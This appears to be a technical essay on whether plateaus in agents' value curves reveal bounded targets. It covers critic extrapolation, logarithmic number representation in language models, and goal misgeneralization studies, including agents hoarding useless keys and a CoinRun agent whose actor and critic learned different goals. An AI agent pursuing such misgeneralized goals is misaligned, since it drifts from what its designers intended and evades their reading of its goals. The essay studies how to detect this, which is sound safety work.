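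This doesn't prove that the models have one set of values for ratings and another for choices. Marks and Vollberg point out that a choice always involves a comparison, and comparison also made the ratings more linear. Eight of the nine models rated gains more intensely than equal losses in single questions, but this difference mostly disappeared in choices.

Training with rewards is unlikely to explain the flat ratings, because a version of Llama 3.1 trained only to predict text had an exponent of about 0.07, although it answered slightly different prompts. The curve may come from how people write about money, as the earlier example of the diminishing effect of dollars suggested.

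### Do language models compress numbers?

A reading could also flatten because the model represents large numbers as close together. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained linear probes on addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits. Despite the title, the probes predicted the logarithm of each number. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) also uses probes for the logarithm. Zhu and colleagues found that pushing a model's activations towards larger numbers made its answer larger in up to 73% of cases, so this direction in the activations had some effect on the output.

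The same network can seem to have a compressed scale or a fairly ordinary one, depending on which direction in its activations researchers measure. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) measured the factor by which the gaps between successive powers of ten grow along a given direction. Each gap would be ten times the last on an ordinary scale and the same size on a logarithmic one. Along the direction in which the activations varied most, the factor was between 0.54 and 1.33 in six models, which is close to logarithmic or even more compressed. Along the direction that best matched the numbers, it was between 1.15 and 14.87.

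Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the distances between whole activation patterns for numbers from 1 to 1,000, rather than choosing a single direction. In the layers of a Llama model where the pattern was clearest, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in these distances, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14% to 32%. The logarithmic scale also fit better in a Mistral model and a Qwen model. Small numbers are much more common than large ones in text, which may be why models learn to separate them more finely. Cacioli argues that a linear probe can still work well because a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range.

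The layers that represent amounts on a compressed scale may not be the ones that models use to compare them. When Cacioli pushed Llama's activations along a magnitude direction in an early layer, the model's comparisons shifted about four times as much as they did with random pushes. In a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, they shifted only 1.2 times as much. A value estimate read from that later layer could therefore flatten even if the model's choices still depended on the full amount.

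This matters for the test in which a language model manages a store with up to 80 units. If the reading under the instruction to hold as many units as possible followed the logarithm of the stock, it would rise by 0.69 between 10 and 20 units but by only 0.29 between 60 and 80. The logarithmic utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to models' choices might likewise reflect how models represent numbers as well as what they prefer.

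Plotting the reading against the logarithm of the amount helps separate the explanations. A reading that is only compressed becomes a straight line, while one with a threshold still goes flat at the target. The researcher could also put the same numbers in prompts where they have no value, for example as shelf numbers. If the reading bends the same way there, the bend comes from the numbers.

### Checks before calling a plateau a target

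1. Use γ and the usual number of steps per unit to calculate where discounting alone would flatten the curve.
2. Vary the amount held and the amount available separately.
3. Look in the training code for clipped rewards, a fixed range of values and rescaling, and convert the critic's output back to ordinary units.
4. Change γ, the speed of collection and the critic's range one at a time. A bend that moves with any of them is probably not a target.
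5. Compare the agent's choices between adding and holding above the bend, as well as the critic's estimates for the two actions.
6. With a language model, ask about amounts both one at a time and together, allow answers without an upper limit, and repeat the test with numbers that carry no value.

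## What happens at amounts the agent never met in training?

Checking a plateau for other causes helps only if the critic has learned something about the amounts in question. An agent that holds its target well rarely reaches amounts far from it, so its critic learns little about them. Suppose the setpoint agent in the store takes its best action on 90% of steps and picks one of its three actions at random on the rest. Once it has settled at ten units, it will hold fifteen about once in 18 million steps. To see the value curve turn down, a researcher needs estimates at fifteen, twenty and fifty units, where the critic has the least training data.

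The problem is milder for a threshold agent, which may go above ten during training because it isn't penalized for doing so. A setpoint agent may also overshoot early in training, while it still acts badly. But the critic then learns the return to expect from an agent that acts badly, and later updates can overwrite even that. The critic's output at fifty units depends mostly on how its network extrapolates.

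### Straight lines past the edge of the data

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the output of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line as the input moves outward in any direction. The gap between the slope and its final value shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is how far out the input is. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in tiny steps to minimize squared error.

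Ordinary networks behaved much the same way. Xu and colleagues trained networks with two or four layers on simple functions such as squares, cosines and square roots, then tracked their predictions outward from the edge of the training data. In more than 96% of cases, a straight line fitted these predictions almost perfectly (R² above 0.99). Networks built from tanh units, which level off at both ends, extrapolated well only when the function they were learning also had that shape.

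If a critic extrapolates in a straight line, its estimates beyond the training data depend heavily on the slope at the edge of that data. With reward on the level, the threshold agent's value rises from 99 at nine units to 100 at ten. If its critic was trained only on zero to ten units, a straight continuation gives 110 at twenty, and the goal looks open-ended. The estimated advantage of adding a unit at twenty is also wrong because it comes from the same line. It is 0.9 × (111 − 110) = +0.9, when the true advantage is 0. A critic trained on up to twelve units might have learned the start of the flat stretch and continued that instead. Its flat estimate at fifty units would then be correct, but it would be the same if the reward started growing again at thirty.

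Critics trained by reinforcement learning also extrapolate trends beyond their data. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) trained a critic on a fixed set of recorded actions and then looked for the actions it rated highest. In four datasets, the recorded actions averaged 62% to 84% of the maximum allowed size, while the top-rated actions were 95% to 99% of it. The critic's estimates apparently kept rising beyond the recorded actions, up to the maximum allowed size. These percentages describe the size of movements, not amounts held, so this is only indirect evidence about value curves.

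### Drifting back to the average

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that networks with large inputs, such as images and text, instead tended to move towards a constant prediction as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was usually close to the single prediction with the lowest average training loss, which for squared error is the average training label. This held across eight datasets and three kinds of training loss, in both convolutional networks and transformers.

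Kang and colleagues traced this to shrinking activations. An unfamiliar input produces activations that line up less well with the next layer's weights than a familiar input's do, so its signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then comes mainly from the biases, which are constants the network adds whatever the input is. The researchers calculated the output from the biases alone and found it was close to the best guess possible without seeing the input.

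In one of their experiments, a network served as something like a critic, predicting the reward for naming each of ten kinds of object in an image (+1 if right, −4 if wrong) and for abstaining (0). Choosing a name at random earns −3.5 on average. As the researchers added noise to the images, the predicted rewards moved towards −3.5 for every name and 0 for abstaining, so the system abstained more often.

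The drift has exceptions. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs gave higher ages as one kind of noise increased, perhaps because it treated rough texture as wrinkles. A picture of fifty fuel cells might similarly raise a critic's value estimate, since it contains more of something the critic already responds to. Kang and colleagues left reinforcement learning methods such as Q-learning to future work.

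The two patterns would lead to different mistakes in the store. Suppose three agents train with rewards based on the level in the store and never hold more than ten units. Two have a threshold or a setpoint at ten, and the third has an open-ended goal but trains in a store with room for only ten. A researcher enlarges the store and reads each critic's value estimate at twenty units. The last column assumes that the agents spent nearly all their training at ten units.

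| Goal | True value at 20 units | If the critic continues in a straight line | If the critic drifts to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 10 | 100 | 110 | About 100 |
| Setpoint at 10 | −41.4 | 10 | About 0 |
| Open-ended | 290 | 110 | About 100 |

As in the small warehouse, nothing in training distinguished the threshold agent from the open-ended one, so their critics give the same estimates however they extrapolate. The setpoint agent looks open-ended if its critic continues in a straight line, and like a threshold agent if its critic drifts.

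Drift towards the average can even make an open-ended agent appear to have a setpoint. Suppose a critic is trained evenly on amounts from zero to fifteen units and learns the agent's true values, which rise steadily from 90 to 240. The average value is 165, so the curve would climb to 240 at fifteen units and then fall back towards 165 beyond that.

### One layer can change the shape

A small design choice can determine whether a network's predictions keep rising outside its training range. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard average and spread. The paper proves that very wide networks without it can make predictions that grow without limit after training on some datasets. With one such layer anywhere in the network, the average prediction over random starting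 weights stays bounded for any training data.

In another experiment, small networks were trained on a wave, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the training data, the plain networks continued the trend they had at its edge. Those with layer normalisation soon levelled off, even when trained on a straight line. A critic with layer normalisation could therefore show a plateau just beyond its training range even for an agent whose value really rises forever.

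Levelling off can still be the better guess. When Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on small proteins and tested them on larger ones, the networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation in a measure of structure, against 31% for plain networks. The researchers caution that a bounded prediction isn't always correct.

Designers add layer normalisation to critics to stop value estimates from exploding at unfamiliar inputs, as in *WOMBET* (2026), a method for reusing experience from one environment in another. But a bounded curve can rise a long way before it flattens. In the study of recorded actions, the actions rated highest by a critic with layer normalisation were still 94% to 99% of the maximum size. When the same study fitted a simple cone-shaped function using layer normalisation, multiplying the target values by 100 made predictions outside the data noticeably lower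 relative to those inside. Multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change what an agent prefers, so the part of a value curve outside the data may reflect the training set-up more than the goal.

A researcher can measure the effect by training two networks of the same design as the agent's critic, one on a curve that rises forever and one on a curve that levels off at ten, using only the amounts the agent met in training. If both networks give flat estimates around fifty, a flat estimate from the critic there is not evidence that the agent has a target.

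### Keys that open nothing

Gaps in training can affect what an agent pursues as well as what its critic predicts. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) was the first to demonstrate, in deep reinforcement learning, agents that stay competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. For example, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze went for a yellow gem 89% of the time when given a choice between the gem and a red line.

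Their Keys and Chests game bears most directly on the question of targets. The agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses one key to open each chest. It earns a reward for opening chests but not for picking up keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test mazes, the agent detoured to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest the agent learned this goal partly because keys gave more frequent feedback than chests did.

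An agent needs no more keys than there are chests. With k keys and c chests, it can open min(k, c) chests, which is the threshold formula again. In training, c was always twice k, so the formula reduced to k. The agent may have failed to stop collecting keys simply because it had never met one it couldn't use.

Whether this counts as an open-ended goal depends partly on the definition. The agent does pursue useless keys, which would be a problem under any definition if keys were dangerous. But its training was equally consistent with a bounded desire for keys, and a little experience with surplus keys might have produced one. Langosco and colleagues didn't examine the critic in this game, so the experiment doesn't show whether the critic's value estimate would also have kept rising.

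### A critic that peaks at the wall

The researchers examined the critic in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

The critic estimated the value of 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to value reaching the end wall.

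The researchers then made the wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent that shared the critic's goal should have stopped there or turned back. Instead, the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value the wall, even though the two shared most of their network. Both goals called for the same moves in the training levels, so training did not push the actor and critic toward the same goal.

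A plot of the critic's estimate against distance travelled would have risen to a peak at the wall and then fallen, like the curve for a setpoint. Anyone who inferred a setpoint from it would have been wrong about the agent's behaviour every time. The training levels had nothing beyond the wall, so the lower estimates there may have been poor guesses about unfamiliar images. The inference would still be unreliable, because a researcher looking for a target would be using the critic's estimates in equally unfamiliar situations. Similarly, an agent could keep adding units after its critic's estimate levels off at ten.

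### How rare can surplus be?

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. More variety was needed in a maze where the cheese had always been in the top right corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large region.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt Keys and Chests and varied how often the agent met a surplus of keys. Most levels had three keys and ten chests, while the rest had ten keys and three chests. The share of surplus levels was zero in some runs and ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten in others. With ordinary training, agents kept collecting too many keys until about 10% of levels had a surplus. The share needed depends on the task. In another maze, where the agent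 had to learn to seek cheese rather than the dish it usually came on, separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough.

One of their theorems shows why a few surplus levels may not be enough. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and training stops once the agent's average return is within ε of the best possible. If levels that expose the wrong goal make up at most a fraction ε of training, an agent can pursue the wrong goal in all of them and still meet this standard. In Keys and Chests, the penalty for hoarding is also small. With their discount factor of 0.999, a 40-step detour before opening any chests reduces the return by about 4%. If one level in a hundred has a surplus, the average reduction is only about 0.04%. A longer detour can reduce the return further by leaving chests unopened, because episodes end after 128 steps.

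Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return on a level and the best possible return there. A hoarding agent has high regret on surplus levels, so it trains on more of them. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best return on any mix of levels, including mixes it never met in training.

In practice, the results depended on how well the training method could estimate regret. The most flexible method, ACCEL, keeps a collection of high-regret levels and makes edited copies of them. When the researchers calculated the best possible return exactly, ACCEL produced agents that handled surplus well at every share of surplus levels above zero, even one in 100,000. The exact calculation required comparing 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests for each level. When ACCEL instead used the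 highest return the agent had achieved on a level, it did worse in Keys and Chests than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in surplus levels, so agents rarely do well there by luck, and the method can treat a poor result as nearly the best possible.

ACCEL could still work without any surplus levels in the original mix if its edits could create them. Someone has to know that surplus is worth including, or at least allow for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in those rare levels.

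The keys-and-chests study measured hoarding by the average number of keys an agent carried, since carrying more than three is suspicious when a level has only three chests. It did not report how the critic's value estimate changed with the number of keys. Its agents would be ideal for testing this because they differ mainly in how much surplus they met in training. If the estimate levels off at three keys only in agents that met enough surplus to stop hoarding, missing experience probably explains why it doesn't level off in the others. If it also levels off in agents that met less surplus and still hoard, the critic has learned the target before the actor has.

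### Filling the gap

The simplest way to train a critic at high amounts is to start some episodes there. Suppose the setpoint agent trains for a million steps in episodes of 100 steps. If 1% of episodes begin at twenty units, the agent passes through fifteen at least 100 times on its way down. Otherwise it would probably never reach fifteen. But this gives no direct information about amounts above the highest starting point, and some amounts are too large to train on safely.

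Comparing several critics can show where training data are sparse or missing. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that estimates can vary far more for states and actions that are rare in the training data. A researcher could train ten critics from different random weights and distrust the curve wherever their estimates diverge. Agreement is less informative, because beyond the training data ten ReLU networks may all continue the same straight line, and ten networks with layer normalisation may all level off.

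The way a system combines its critics can also affect the shape of the curve. *WOMBET* uses the lowest estimate from its group, which guards against overestimation where the critics disagree. If ten critics' errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest estimate is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. As the critics disagree more at amounts outside the training range, the lowest estimate falls further below the rest and can make a rising curve level off or peak, so a researcher should plot each critic separately.

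A researcher can also check the critic's predictions by starting the agent at twenty units, letting it act and adding up the discounted reward. For the threshold agent whose critic extrapolates in a straight line, the estimate is 110 and the actual return is 100, so the false rise is obvious. The one-step temporal-difference error is much less sensitive. If the agent stays at twenty units, the error is 10 + 0.9 × 110 − 110 = −1, a tenth the size of the critic's overestimate. With γ at 0.999, it would be a thousandth.

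The critic's weights must stay frozen during this check. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) points out that an agent that acts and keeps learning would collect new data and correct its extrapolation errors. Learning during the test would therefore change the estimates being tested. Even if the critic predicts well, the actor's choices at twenty units need a separate test, as CoinRun shows.

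### Could retraining create the plateau?

If the critic is unreliable above the target, the researcher can retrain the whole agent with plenty of surplus and plot the curve again. But the retraining may have created any plateau that appears. An agent that once wanted every key might have learned from it to stop at three.

Some training methods deliberately bend the value curve. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* proposes pushing the critic's estimates towards the lowest possible value for actions far beyond what the agent can do, typically 100 to 1,000 times the agent's limit. This makes the estimates decline outside the data, so the agent prefers actions it has evidence about. A similar penalty on large amounts would produce a peak that reflected the penalty, whatever the agent's earlier goals were.

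The objection matters little to a developer who wants to build an agent with a target, since the retrained agent is the one people will use. The developer still has to test it beyond the new training range. If retraining covered amounts up to twenty, the developer could test amounts up to forty and compare the results with those of an uncapped agent retrained on the same range. If both agents' value estimates are flat between twenty and forty, the likely cause is how the network extrapolates.

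The objection is much more serious when the aim is to identify the original agent's goals. Researchers can freeze the actor and train a new critic on its behaviour, but that critic, like a probe trained on return, reflects the reward the researchers chose. For the key-hoarding agent, it would show that surplus keys bring no extra reward, even though the actor kept collecting them. The actor's choices when it first encounters a surplus, before any update, are better evidence, although they too may result from unfamiliarity.

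Retraining two copies of the agent might still help show whether its original goal was bounded. Both copies would encounter the same surplus, but only one would be rewarded for units beyond the target. If the original agent's goal already stopped at the target, the copy that earns nothing for the surplus should need less retraining than the other. The same difference could arise if a value curve that levels off is easier for the network to learn than one that keeps rising, so the researcher would have to repeat the comparison on agents that had encountered surplus from the start of training and whose goals were already clear.
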